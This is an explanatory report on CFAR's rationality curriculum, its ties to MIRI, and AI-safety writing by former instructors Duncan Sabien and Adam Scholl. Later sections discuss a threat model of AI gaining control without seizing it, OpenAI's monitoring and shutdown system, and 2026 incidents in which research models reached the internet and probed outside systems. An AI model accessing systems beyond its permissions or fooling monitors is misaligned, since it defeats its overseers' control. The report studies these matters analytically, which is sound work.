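# CFAR's instructors and curriculum developers and their later work on AI alignment

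## What CFAR taught, who taught it and how AI came in

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops. It began work in 2012, and its staff page lists Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Andrew Critch and Michael "Valentine" Smith as cofounders. The staff use "rationality" to mean forming true beliefs and acting well on them. Much of the early material came from the Sequences, a long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky that is a founding text of LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and the risks of AI.

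Yudkowsky also cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In CFAR's early years, MIRI did mathematical research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It now mainly warns that superintelligence, AI that substantially outperforms humans at all intellectual tasks, would probably cause human extinction. The two organizations were close from the start. Anna Salamon (2025) recalls in *What's going on at CFAR?* that she initially built up CFAR at Yudkowsky's suggestion, to give people who worked on AI risk a community where they felt less alone. Some of her cofounders had joined for other reasons, and this difference later caused trouble.

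### A workshop and the work behind it

A standard workshop lasts four and a half days. According to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), about 25 participants stay in a large house, usually in shared rooms. They take classes with many exercises in pairs, talk over meals and into the evening, and spend a good deal of time applying the techniques to their own problems. Between 2012 and 2020 CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or more, and Salamon estimates that it has hosted roughly 1,900 guests in its whole history.

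One typical class covers trigger-action plans, which tie an intended action to a specific cue. Someone who keeps forgetting to look up a school's application rules might choose the squeak of the bedroom chair as the reminder. Another covers double crux, in which two people who disagree look for an underlying question they also disagree on, where whoever turned out to be wrong would change their mind about the original dispute. According to *Applications are open for CFAR workshops in Prague this fall* (2022), CFAR took trigger-action plans from academic psychology, adapted an introspective practice called Focusing from the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin, and developed double crux itself.

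Largely the same people teach and develop CFAR's classes. They try a class, watch what participants do with it, change it and try again. According to CFAR's 2025/6 fundraising page, about eight part-time curriculum developers now run weekly sessions with one or two volunteers at a time and meet every two weeks to compare notes. In CFAR's December 2019 question-and-answer thread on LessWrong, one participant called the product "trade knowledge", which a craftsman builds up by trial and error, as distinct from knowledge that scientists test by trying to falsify it. That description fits most of the curriculum, so readers should expect the evidence to come more from practice than from scientific tests.

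### One technique: Murphyjitsu

Many of the classes are based on what CFAR calls the inner simulator, the intuitive sense of what will happen next. People who see a laptop balanced on the edge of a table in a busy office expect it to fall, and they reach that expectation without reasoning. *Murphyjitsu* (2022), a chapter of the handbook that the former instructor Duncan Sabien wrote for CFAR, contrasts this sense with explicit, verbal reasoning. Intuition is quick and learns from experience, while verbal reasoning handles abstractions and comparisons better but is slow and prone to wishful thinking. The technique uses intuition to check plans made with verbal reasoning.

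Someone who wants to swim before work twice a week first writes a plan concrete enough to picture, such as going to the pool at half past six on Tuesdays and Thursdays, with the bag by the door the night before. The swimmer then imagines receiving a message from three months in the future with news that the plan failed, and asks how surprising that would be. If the answer is "not very", the swimmer treats the failure as a fact and asks what caused it. An explanation tends to come quickly, for example that the swimmer switched off the alarm after a late Monday. The swimmer then chooses a single action to address that cause, such as arranging to meet a colleague at the pool.

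The swimmer then repeats the exercise, imagining that the plan has failed even with the colleague included. This time the swimmer pictures the colleague going on holiday and neither of them starting again afterwards, so the swimmer books a paid lesson for the week after the holiday. The exercise ends when the swimmer would be shocked to hear that the plan had failed.

The chapter cites an experiment in which 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as possible. They predicted 48.6 days on average and took 55.5. This shows that simply asking what could go wrong is not enough, though it doesn't show that Murphyjitsu does better. Research supports one step of the technique, imagining that an outcome has already happened. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in 1989 that people who do this think of more plausible routes to the outcome, and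 the decision researcher Gary Klein built his "premortem" for business projects on the same finding. The chapter reports strong anecdotal support for the technique as a whole, but no formal research.

It also describes where intuition misleads. A driver who skids on ice for the first time often brakes hard, because braking has always stopped the car before. People can feel just as sure of their intuitions outside their experience as within it. This is a minor problem for a swimming plan but a more serious one for a school whose staff increasingly cared about superintelligence, which nobody has experienced.

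### Who held which role

CFAR's staff page gives titles but few dates of service. The best starting point for dates is a list Sabien later posted from memory of who was on staff when he arrived in October 2015 and when he left in October 2018. He warned that he might have missed someone. One of the three people he had marked as part-time in 2018 (Salamon, Eli Tyre and Logan Strohl) questioned his categories in a reply and reported having been part-time in the earlier years as well. The list is therefore unreliable on when people began working part-time, which matters for Tyre.

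The staff page confirms the roles of Tyre, Adam Scholl, Dan Keys and Kenzi Amodei, and lists all four as former staff. It omits Sabien, but Salamon says he was Curriculum Director for much of his time there. She says he was there from 2015 to 2019, a year longer than his own list shows. In the 2019 thread, a former staff member, evidently Sabien, wrote that his work ended in October 2018, but in 2025 Sabien described three years that ended in 2019. Both could be true if he had a reduced role in the last few months.

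| Person | Role at CFAR | Tenure | What the dates rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duncan Sabien | Curriculum Director; wrote the handbook | October 2015 to October 2018, with some connection into 2019 | His own statements and Salamon's |
| Adam Scholl | Instructor and special projects | On staff by October 2018 and still in June 2020; a former instructor by December 2025 | 2018: Sabien's memory alone. 2020: Scholl's own comments. 2025: Salamon |
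| Eli Tyre | Research and special projects | Part-time in October 2018; start and end unknown | Sabien's memory alone |
| Dan Keys | Research and data analysis | June 2012 to at least December 2019 | His own statement in the 2019 thread |
| Kenzi Amodei | Curriculum developer and head of operations | Full-time in October 2015; left before October 2018 | Sabien's memory alone |

The pandemic explains Scholl's later date. In June 2020, while still on staff, he wrote that CFAR was on sabbatical. The staff were reading and studying, and had not yet decided whether to run online workshops, mentor people by video or help other organizations.

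Other instructors have worked on AI. Critch later wrote technical work on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. According to CFAR, John Salvatier, a current instructor, has worked with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future course of AI.

### How AI entered the work

The first large joint program was a three-week summer school that CFAR ran for MIRI in July 2015. It was free to the people CFAR invited and aimed to improve their technical research on aligning superintelligence. A second followed in June 2016, with 14 attendees who ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) credits the 2015 program with helping it find one full-time and two part-time researchers. For comparison, Salamon estimates that the whole field had perhaps five full-time workers in 2008. The summer schools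 continued, and *AI Summer Fellows Program* (2018) advertised one for 20 to 24 participants.

CFAR made its connection to AI safety official in December 2016. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (2016), Salamon wrote that CFAR's staff cared a great deal about AI safety, and argued that the quality of people's thinking held that work back more than any shortage of people who endorsed the cause. CFAR would therefore try to improve individual and group thinking among the relatively few people tackling existential risks. Her slogan was "Brier-boosting, not signal-boosting", after the Brier score, which measures how far a forecaster's probabilities fall from what happens. Readers soon pointed out that lower Brier scores are better. CFAR would continue its general workshops, partly because Salamon valued an independent rationality community and partly because CFAR needed the fees.

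Critics soon objected, including a recent participant who had been willing to attend partly because CFAR at least appeared separate from MIRI. Nine days later Salamon answered them in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016), and a donor who had attended one of the first camps, in 2011, replied with the most detailed case against her. He argued that if the staff both worked and socialized with people who ranked AI risk first, they would be tempted to find and teach only the methods of reasoning that supported that ranking. Progress on AI risk is also very hard to measure, so nobody could tell whether the methods worked. A defender replied that an open commitment lets members of a group rely on one another's priorities when they make plans, and that a nominally neutral organization cannot offer this. The donor accepted that AI seminars were worth running but objected to making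 them the whole mission.

Salamon answered by promising that CFAR would give students all the information they would want from their own standpoint, even where the staff thought it misleading, and would introduce them to skilled thinkers, whatever their views. She also promised that CFAR would do nothing that "would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known". Galef and Smith had joined in 2012 to create an organization with no preferred cause, and Salamon admitted that she had "goofed this up" with both of them, more through poor planning than by design.

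From 2018 CFAR and MIRI also ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a five-day workshop that by 2019 took place about every two months. It combined rationality classes with material on AI risk and was aimed more at programmers than the mathematical summer schools were. Salamon, a MIRI board member, said in the 2019 thread that much of her work with MIRI was also CFAR work, such as these workshops and help with MIRI's hiring. In an undated press kit from about this time, CFAR said many of its coaching hours were geared toward placing promising mathematicians and programmers in organizations that address existential risk. The standard workshops stayed open to everyone.

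The fullest reason given in the thread for combining the two is psychological. One staff member suggested, half as a joke, that CFAR's real name should be the "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios". This person had found that taking the prospect of superintelligence seriously often disorients people more than losing a childhood religion. They may conclude, for instance, that ordinary life and friendships no longer matter. An institution could collect what had helped people who had faced this earlier and pass it on. In another reply, the writer accepted that CFAR had mostly moved away from teaching explicit probabilistic forecasting and toward generating hypotheses, noticing confusion and "not going insane when thinking about x-risk". The writer thought alignment researchers lacked those skills more than forecasting, but would still have moved somewhat back toward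 forecasting in case the core assumptions were wrong.

People in the thread argued mostly about what the new direction had done to the teaching, and little, at least openly, about whether AI mattered. Ben Pace, a LessWrong contributor, complained that at least a quarter of the people at CFAR events, and perhaps some of the staff, no longer shared the explicit style of reasoning that the Sequences had taught. A staff member replied that five of the staff had read the Sequences, two had read about a third, and two had read little. Another staff member defended the time CFAR had spent on circling, a group exercise in which people say what they are feeling and guess at what others feel, arguing that researchers need to communicate hunches they cannot yet put into words. That person conceded that this rationale had not reached all the staff, and that a few seemed to practice circling for its own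 sake. Scholl had recently written that CFAR was bad at explaining its goals and strategy to outsiders, and "even to each other".

Salamon wrote in 2025 that most of CFAR's donations from 2012 to 2020 had come from donors concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way. She wrote that she had been frightened about AI the whole time, and had judged which participants were worth attention largely by whether they might do good safety work, give money or spread the culture. In the comments on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, Sabien wrote that certain staff members had agendas, often undisclosed, that they sometimes put before participants' interests. He thought that for more than 95% of participants this had not been a problem.

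If he is right, CFAR broke the central point of its December 2016 promise, since an undisclosed agenda works less well once people know about it. His charge is hard to assess because he named no incidents, and another commenter objected that nobody could judge or answer it without details. He has also written, in *CFAR Participant Handbook now available to all*, that CFAR let him go, so he may not be a neutral witness. Still, Salamon's account of her own priorities supports the milder part of what he says, though she does not describe deceiving anyone.

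### After 2020

CFAR stopped its regular workshops during the pandemic, ran a series in the Czech Republic in 2022, and then had little public activity until September 2025, when it announced two pilot workshops. It also asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, to avoid claiming to be the only one. It charged between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on income, and advised people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away or consult a psychiatrist first. CFAR's *November 2025 workshop pilot program* reports that the first pilot took place that month and went well. The second was held near Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (2026) announced another in the San Francisco Bay Area for 30 September to 4 October.

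The purpose has changed more than the material, about two thirds of which comes from the old curriculum. Salamon says that CFAR no longer works backward from the goal of recruiting people into AI safety. All its instructors are now very part-time, which she thinks is healthier for them and makes it easier for CFAR to change course or close. Among former colleagues, Scholl publicly welcomed the revival, while Sabien said he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending.

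CFAR's funding is uncertain. It received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor in 2025, but its year-end appeal fell short of its goal. Salamon no longer argues that a donation to CFAR is a donation toward surviving AI. She writes that if the new version of CFAR cannot support itself financially, she will close the organization rather than return to the old version.

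## Duncan Sabien: why an AI would not need to seize power

Duncan Sabien, who wrote CFAR's handbook, later went to work for MIRI. In 2025, he wrote in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that he "currently works for MIRI" and had held a variety of positions there, but he gave no title or starting date. He answered questions about how MIRI budgets and chooses projects, and on MIRI's blog he asked readers for ideas for advertising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. It is uncertain whether he still worked there in late 2026.

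In *Takeover Not Required*, an essay MIRI published on 14 March 2025, Sabien expects people to willingly give AI systems control of power grids, finance and other infrastructure because they benefit from doing so, and then to miss whatever chance they have to take it back. In his view, a dangerous superintelligence would therefore not need to break out of a laboratory and take over by force, as people often imagine. He sets aside how an AI would come to have goals of its own and why those goals would be bad for people, but he thinks that if a dangerous system needs time and access, humanity will provide both. The essay is part of a MIRI series whose authors speak only for themselves.

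### Why the best system ends up everywhere

Sabien starts with what companies had already done with AI. In 2016 Google used DeepMind's AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. In late 2020 AlphaFold2 began to predict protein structures in seconds, a task that had taken specialists long and laborious work. People soon treat gains like these as the baseline and plan around them. Early safety researchers argued about how strictly laboratories would isolate advanced AI, and assumed that nobody would simply connect it to the internet. Companies now let models write and run code, often with little oversight, and customers connect the models to their own tools and databases.

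Sabien infers that the first system able to threaten humanity will probably already be running much of the economy. It would almost by definition be the most capable system available, and businesses buy the most capable one they can afford. He concedes that different systems might continue to lead at different tasks. But every major laboratory wants to build one that leads at all of them, and AI makes switching systems cheaper by converting old data and software.

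This skips a stage, because the company that builds a new model has it before any customer does. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) explains how OpenAI handles that period. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. It tightened its rules after one of its research models got into another company's systems in July. Sabien's account gives little reason to expect such restraint. OpenAI's next step before public release is much closer to what he predicted. Its staff use the new model for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk but does it anyway, partly to learn how the model behaves in real work.

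### Two trading firms

Sabien expects people who use AI cautiously to lose out to competitors who act on its advice without checking it. He imagines two investment firms with equally good AI for day trading. The first employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, by asking the AI to explain itself, studying its code and running simulations. The second does whatever the AI recommends. Once the AI reliably outperforms human traders, the second firm earns far more, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. He thinks the same holds wherever AI is powerful, since its most valuable plans would be ones people cannot understand, just as a dog with an upset stomach could not understand the reasoning that leads to antibiotics and steel scalpels.

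He gives no profit figures, so the ones here are invented. The firm that checks makes 20 trades a day and the other makes 1,000. Each trade earns $100, but occasionally one also causes a loss of $100,000. In this example, checking catches all of these errors and takes time but no money.

| Invented error rate | Firm that does not check, average per day | Firm that checks, per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $2,000 |
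| 1 trade in 10,000 | $90,000 | $2,000 |
| 1 trade in 2,000 | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| 1 trade in 1,020 | about $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 1 trade in 500 | loss of $100,000 | $2,000 |

The firm that checks makes more money if errors are more common than about one in 1,020 trades. In general, it makes more when the error rate exceeds (g/L) × (1 − n/N), where g is the gain per trade, L is the loss from an error, and n and N are the daily numbers of trades with and without checking. Speed has little effect on this threshold. If the second firm made 10,000 trades a day instead of 1,000, the threshold would move only from one in 1,020 to one in 1,002, because faster trading multiplies the errors along with the gains.

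The competition step therefore assumes that unchecked decisions still make money after the firm has paid for its mistakes. Sabien makes this assumption when he supposes that the AI reliably outperforms people. It can also hold when the mistakes are expensive but others bear most of the losses. Suppose errors occur once in 200 trades and the firm pays for only a tenth of the damage. It then causes $500,000 of damage a day, pays $50,000 and still makes a $50,000 profit. A liability rule that made it pay in full would turn that profit into a $400,000 loss, and the careful firm would outcompete it.

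Regulation could have a similar effect by requiring every firm to check, though firms in other countries might escape the rule. Visible failures can also change behavior without a new law, as when OpenAI made its rules stricter after July.

These remedies work best when errors are frequent. Suppose one trade in a million causes a loss of $1 billion. The average loss is then $1,000 per trade, ten times the gain, so trading without checks loses money on average. But at 1,000 trades a day, the disaster happens on average only once in 1,000 trading days, or about four years. By then the reckless firm would have earned $100 million and the careful one $2 million, and the careful firm's investors might have left long before. A court could not recover $1 billion from a firm that had earned a tenth of that. Sabien fears a disaster of this kind, but one that no court would survive. People would also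 have few small failures to learn from if an AI hid its aims. So although his argument is weak for everyday mistakes, it is much stronger for the disaster he fears.

The example leaves out a middle option, in which software checks every trade at machine speed and people review the ones it flags. OpenAI does something like this when it monitors all output from its most advanced models during research and staff use. Checking trades this way avoids most of the delay, but the company then has to trust the monitor, and a superintelligence might be able to fool it.

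### Dependence and the lights for Edison

Sabien then argues that each improvement makes an AI harder to remove. He imagines a hospital that used to save 100 lives a week and now saves 200 with AI. Removing the AI would only return the hospital to a number everyone recently accepted, but people would see it as killing 100 patients a week. He does not consider that the hospital might go back to an older, safer AI and keep most of the benefit. That would help only if the older system still ran and the staff still knew how to work with it.

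Nobody can say where superintelligence begins, so some credible expert will always argue that one more step is safe. Sabien compares the shutdown that optimists have in mind to one in Orson Scott Card's sequels to *Ender's Game*, in which humanity agrees to switch off its interstellar internet briefly to remove a threat. As an adult, he finds this harder to believe than faster-than-light communication. No authority is trusted by both left and right, or by all of America, Europe, Russia and China. Opponents could also point to the real harm a shutdown would do. By Sabien's figures, the New York blackout of 2003 lasted 29 hours, affected some 50 million people and caused as many as 90 deaths.

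His historical evidence is the US response to Thomas Edison's death in 1931. He writes that the government briefly considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute, that critics objected to the lost productivity and the danger to life, and that President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

The president's own account differs. In *Statement on a National Tribute to Thomas Alva Edison*, issued on 20 October, Hoover (1931) asked people to turn off their lights, rather than dim them, for one minute the next evening. He had looked into a suggestion to shut off the current at the generating plants and rejected it as "a great peril to life", because fire protection, water supply, elevators and hospitals all needed power. He didn't mention a two-minute plan, a public outcry or concern about productivity, so those details need another source.

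Hoover's version supports the point about dependence better than Sabien's does. Within Edison's lifetime, the country had become so dependent on electricity that a minute without it would have killed people. Hoover's version is weaker support for the claim that organized opposition blocks a shutdown, since an official dropped the idea after checking what harm it would do. He was right to, because a tribute was not worth anyone's life. The voluntary part also worked, with households across the country complying on a day's notice, according to American Heritage. But switching off a lamp for a minute takes almost no effort, and the tribute still worked if a neighbor left one on.

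### Fabricated options

Sabien calls "we can just shut it down" a fabricated option, a term he introduced on LessWrong in 2021 in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options*. He later published a shorter version of the essay on the site Clearer Thinking. Sabien explains that people often include among their choices one that seems possible only because they have not thought through the details. For example, someone can easily imagine a world exactly like ours in which gyroscopes do nothing strange, without noticing that such a world would fall apart, as a physicist would. Similarly, a parent who forbids a friendship may imagine that the child will obey and stay just as close. The parent can forbid it, but usually loses some of the child's trust.

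A painless imaginary option does harm by making the best real one look bad in comparison. In the AI essay, the imaginary option is a late shutdown that everyone agrees on and can bear once the danger is plain. The real one is the slow and unpopular work of building, in advance, the institutions that could order a stop. Sabien can therefore accept that people are physically able to switch off servers and still not be reassured. He can also call such a shutdown fabricated while working for an organization whose main aim is to persuade humanity to stop, because he wants people to work for a stop now rather than count on one later.

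Early agreement could be a fabricated option as well. Stopping is easier before the economy depends on AI, but the evidence of danger is also weaker then, and Sabien admits that people can easily reply that it is "too soon for a shutdown." His plan works only if belief in the threat grows faster than dependence on the technology, and he gives little reason to expect that. But in his earlier essay, he advises readers to treat "fabricated option" as a hypothesis to check in each case, and he points out that people can sometimes create an option that does not exist yet if they face the constraints.

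To catch such options, Sabien tells readers to look at the world as it is, "play the video forward" without adding any miracles, and notice what they expect to see. This closely resembles Murphyjitsu, in which people use their inner simulator to predict how a plan will fail. In the earlier essay he recommends both Murphyjitsu and double crux for dealing with fabricated options. He does not mention CFAR or its techniques in the MIRI essay, so he does not draw the comparison with the video himself.

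Intuition is a poor guide to superintelligence, but Sabien is asking readers to predict how governments and voters would behave, which they have watched for years. Intuition can fail there too. In January 2020, few people would have predicted that governments around the world would close schools, borders and businesses within weeks, despite the enormous cost and loud opposition. But those governments could see people dying, and each could partly protect its own population by acting alone. An AI shutdown might have to happen before anyone died, and in every country with a leading laboratory.

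### OpenAI's off switch

Sabien remarked in passing that nothing like an off switch existed for advanced AI. He imagined a president ordering every AI laboratory to shut down immediately, and thought it unclear what would happen next. In 2026 OpenAI built a switch for its own research. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a model in training gained limited access to the internet. The switch, described in OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026), can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

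A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), explains how Control Room works. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the servers check whether the job still has permission and reject the request. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because permissions are stored temporarily. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers reject all such requests until it works again.

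The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the September incident, monitors caught the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job. OpenAI now stops jobs automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

This answers part of Sabien's remark. One company can stop its own jobs quickly, and was willing to give up eleven days of work on its best models. But the pause affected only internal development. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on kept running, so no hospital or business had to manage without them. OpenAI says it can also take its public services offline. Sabien never doubted that such shutdowns were technically possible, and the September pause did not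 test whether anyone would withdraw AI that an economy relies on.

The politics of that month fit his argument fairly well. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown, and President Trump had agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that Trump then ruled out "putting on brakes" because the United States was ahead of China. Concern had spread further than Sabien's essay might suggest, but it had not produced an agreement to stop.

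Some people were trying to build the missing institutions. In August, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). OpenAI has promised, in a statement of its policy plans, to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Slowing or stopping new development would be easier to agree on than removing systems already in use, and by Sabien's reasoning it would be most useful early.

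### His defense of the MIRI book

*Takeover Not Required* does not explain why an AI would want anything harmful. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is meant to, and Sabien has said he agrees with it. An April 2026 copy of his MIRI author page lists only the essay and the call for advertising ideas, but he defended the book at some length on the Effective Altruism Forum, against a user who had cited a critical review by a writer named Collier.

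Sabien stressed that he could not speak for Yudkowsky. As he understands it, the argument does not depend on any particular way of building AI. A system able to end all wars or greatly extend human life would also have to be good at persuading people and acting in the world, and it is far easier to create a system with those abilities that does not care about human flourishing than one that does. Sabien thinks current methods make matters worse, because companies grow their systems through training instead of assembling them from parts they understand. He also finds Yudkowsky's long-standing comparison with the chess program Stockfish compelling, since anyone can predict that Stockfish will win even though nobody can predict its moves.

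Stockfish, however, tries to win because its programmers gave it that goal, so the comparison helps to show who would win a conflict but not that one would happen. Sabien also argues that wide disagreement among AI experts is itself alarming, and contrasts them with nuclear physicists, who agree about what will happen inside a reactor. The disagreement is a good reason for caution, but also a reason not to be very confident in the book's conclusion, since the people who predict disaster may not understand these systems well either.

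The forum user's objection concerns the same gap. The most advanced AI systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking, so their goals are not a random draw from all possible goals. The number of uncaring minds that could exist may therefore matter less than the kind that training tends to produce. Sabien called this "badly, badly wrong" and referred readers to the book's online supplement without restating its answer. One possible reply is that a model can learn to describe human values without acting on them, much as a novelist can write a convincing murderer. OpenAI takes at least part of the worry seriously. It has said that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, though that is far from expecting everyone to die. If the objection is right, much of Sabien's essay still holds. People would still give AI control and struggle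 to take it back, but the result would depend on how well the training had worked.

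## Adam Scholl: safetywashing and the pay of risk evaluators

Sabien argued that competition would push businesses into trusting AI too much. Adam Scholl, a former CFAR instructor, has written more about the companies that build AI and how far to trust their judgments of safety. His essays are short, and he has made much of his case in LessWrong comments, where employees of those companies sometimes reply.

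### A name for misleading claims

*Safetywashing*, which Scholl posted on LessWrong on 1 July 2022, begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. He writes that Chevron spends little maintaining it and many millions on television advertisements featuring it. Environmentalists call this greenwashing, because the company presents itself as better for the environment than it is. Scholl took the story from a book critical of large corporations and admitted that he "wouldn't be stunned" if it were misleading, though he had confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist.

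Scholl accepts that greenwashing often does some good. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably save a little water, and some of the people who put them up sincerely care. But he suspects hotels would care less if water and power were cheaper.

AI alignment was attracting more money and attention every year, so Scholl expected more people to misrepresent their projects as helping with it. His example was a new company that planned to train AI models to use every API in the world (APIs let one program operate another). The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood its reasoning, the work would collect feedback about what people want, and people often wish that AI could act in the physical world more easily. He guessed that the project would do more harm than good. But he had not spoken to anyone there and knew only what was on its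 website, so his example does not establish that anyone was misleading the public.

Scholl thought a name would help because people more easily notice, and so avoid, something they have a word for. He did not invent the term "safetywashing", and a commenter who had worked on AI ethics in 2018 remembered hearing it often at the time.

The longest argument under the essay was about X-Risk Sheets, a questionnaire for researchers who claim that a paper reduces existential risk. A researcher who worked for Dan Hendrycks, whose group had introduced the sheets, recommended them as a remedy because authors would have to explain their reasoning and give evidence. A critic compared them with the safety forms that psychology students fill out before running a study. Most students, the critic said, did what they had already planned and adjusted the form just before the deadline. The critic had spent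 about two years building a platform for forecasting AI, then left because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment. A recent forecasting paper had nevertheless used its sheet to argue that better forecasts would help political leaders cope with AI. The critic thought authors could make a similar connection for almost any AI paper, so the sheets would mostly encourage safetywashing.

The defender replied that authors would make such claims anyway, in conversation and to funders, and could change them to suit the listener. A sheet commits them to one written claim that others can attack. The critic had just attacked the forecasting paper's claim in this way, which is some evidence for the defender. But the critic knew the subject unusually well, and few funders have a reader like that for every paper. The defender wanted only funders and authors who describe their work as AI safety to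 require the sheets, not every conference.

Another commenter was more worried about sincere people. The commenter had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, mainly because it looked like a contribution to safety, and found that most people there seemed to be making the same mistake. Scholl's term "safetywashing" fits such people badly, because they mislead themselves first, and accusing them of dishonesty may only make them defensive.

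In 2024 Richard Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues gave the word a narrower, measurable meaning in a conference paper also called *Safetywashing*. They combined language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of general capability, using the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation between models. They then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with this measure. Some correlated strongly, including those on a well-known test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore improve its score on such a benchmark by building a more capable model, and present that as progress on safety. On tests of dangerous weapons knowledge, more capable models scored as less safe.

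Their method can detect a misleading benchmark even when everyone who uses the benchmark is sincere. It could not have worked on Scholl's example, because that company made a claim about its strategy and reported no safety score.

### Cash instead of stock

Scholl's second essay, *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (7 September 2024), is about the employees who help judge whether a model is safe to build or release. AI companies pay these risk evaluators partly in stock, as they do other staff. An evaluator who finds a model too dangerous may cause the company to delay or abandon it, which would probably reduce the value of the evaluator's own stock. In the comments, Scholl guessed that the people with the most influence over these judgments were company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers, who deliberately attack a model to learn what harm it could do.

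Ryan Greenblatt, who researches how to control untrusted AI at Redwood Research, had raised a similar idea and gave the best objection he knew. The objection is that an alarm is more convincing when raising it costs the evaluator money, because nobody would raise it lightly. Evaluators on the same pay as everyone else also remain part of the group, so colleagues are more likely to accept an expensive decision from them than from people they see as a rival safety faction.

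Whether paying evaluators in cash or stock stops more dangerous models depends on how the company responds to their alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous. Evaluators paid in cash flag nine of the dangerous models and nine safe ones, so half their alarms are right. Evaluators paid in stock raise an alarm only when they are nearly sure, so they flag five dangerous models and one safe one, and five of their six alarms are right. If the company acts on every alarm, it stops nine dangerous models with cash-paid evaluators and five with stock-paid ones. If it ignores evaluators who are wrong half the time, it stops none with cash-paid evaluators. Greenblatt called it a key question whether the bigger problem is evaluators staying quiet or companies not listening.

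Another commenter thought the objection was backwards, since a company's response should depend on the estimated risk and ideally follow rules written beforehand, regardless of what raising the alarm cost the evaluator. Greenblatt agreed, but did not expect companies to work that way. He still favored cash because he was not confident that all evaluators were incorruptible altruists, and he would have been content with stock only if he were.

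Scholl proposed replacing stock with cash only for risk evaluators, which would limit the cost. One commenter estimated that leading AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in stock. At $850,000, replacing the stock would cost about $567,000 per person each year, or $17 million for 30 evaluators, compared with $567 million for 1,000 employees. The commenter then raised a stronger objection, that a company would have to define exactly who does risk evaluation, and staff would find it harder to move in and out of those jobs. Someone replied that companies ought to define this anyway.

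When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, Scholl's criticism led him to explain at length his decision about taking company stock. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing stock would do much to remove it. He decided to accept the stock for now, if he stayed long enough to receive it, and to reconsider as he learned more about his role. The reasons he gave included being able to give money away and his own freedom, security and family. He pointed out that a cash salary can bias people too, since they may keep quiet to protect it.

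Carlsmith also distinguished Scholl's proposal, in which a company pays safety staff in cash and keeps their total pay equal to everyone else's, from a worse version in which people simply expect safety staff to refuse stock. In the worse version, safety staff would earn far less than colleagues who make models more capable, and strong researchers who care about both safety and money might choose capabilities work instead. This is a good reason for the company to change how it pays safety staff rather than leave the decision to individual conscience.

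Scholl had raised the same point on the Effective Altruism Forum with Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Scholl thought Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose most from a pause in AI, and asked whether he was considering converting stock to cash. Karnofsky answered that this was his wife's decision, that her shares carried important votes, and that he could not claim to be impartial in any case. Company leaders cannot claim to be impartial either, because their reputations and life's work depend on the company however they are paid.

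By late 2026 far more money was at stake. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplied that price by the number of shares underlying staff options and restricted stock, and got an average of about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. Individual holdings may differ from the average, which also ignores taxes and the roughly $5.2 billion that staff would have to pay to exercise their options. Still, a 10% fall in the share price would cost someone with an average holding $4.4 million, about five years of the pay that commenters had discussed in 2024.

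More than a third of the total, about $85 billion, was restricted stock that staff had not yet worked long enough to keep. Evaluators who anger their managers and lose their jobs could lose all their restricted stock, even if the share price doesn't change.

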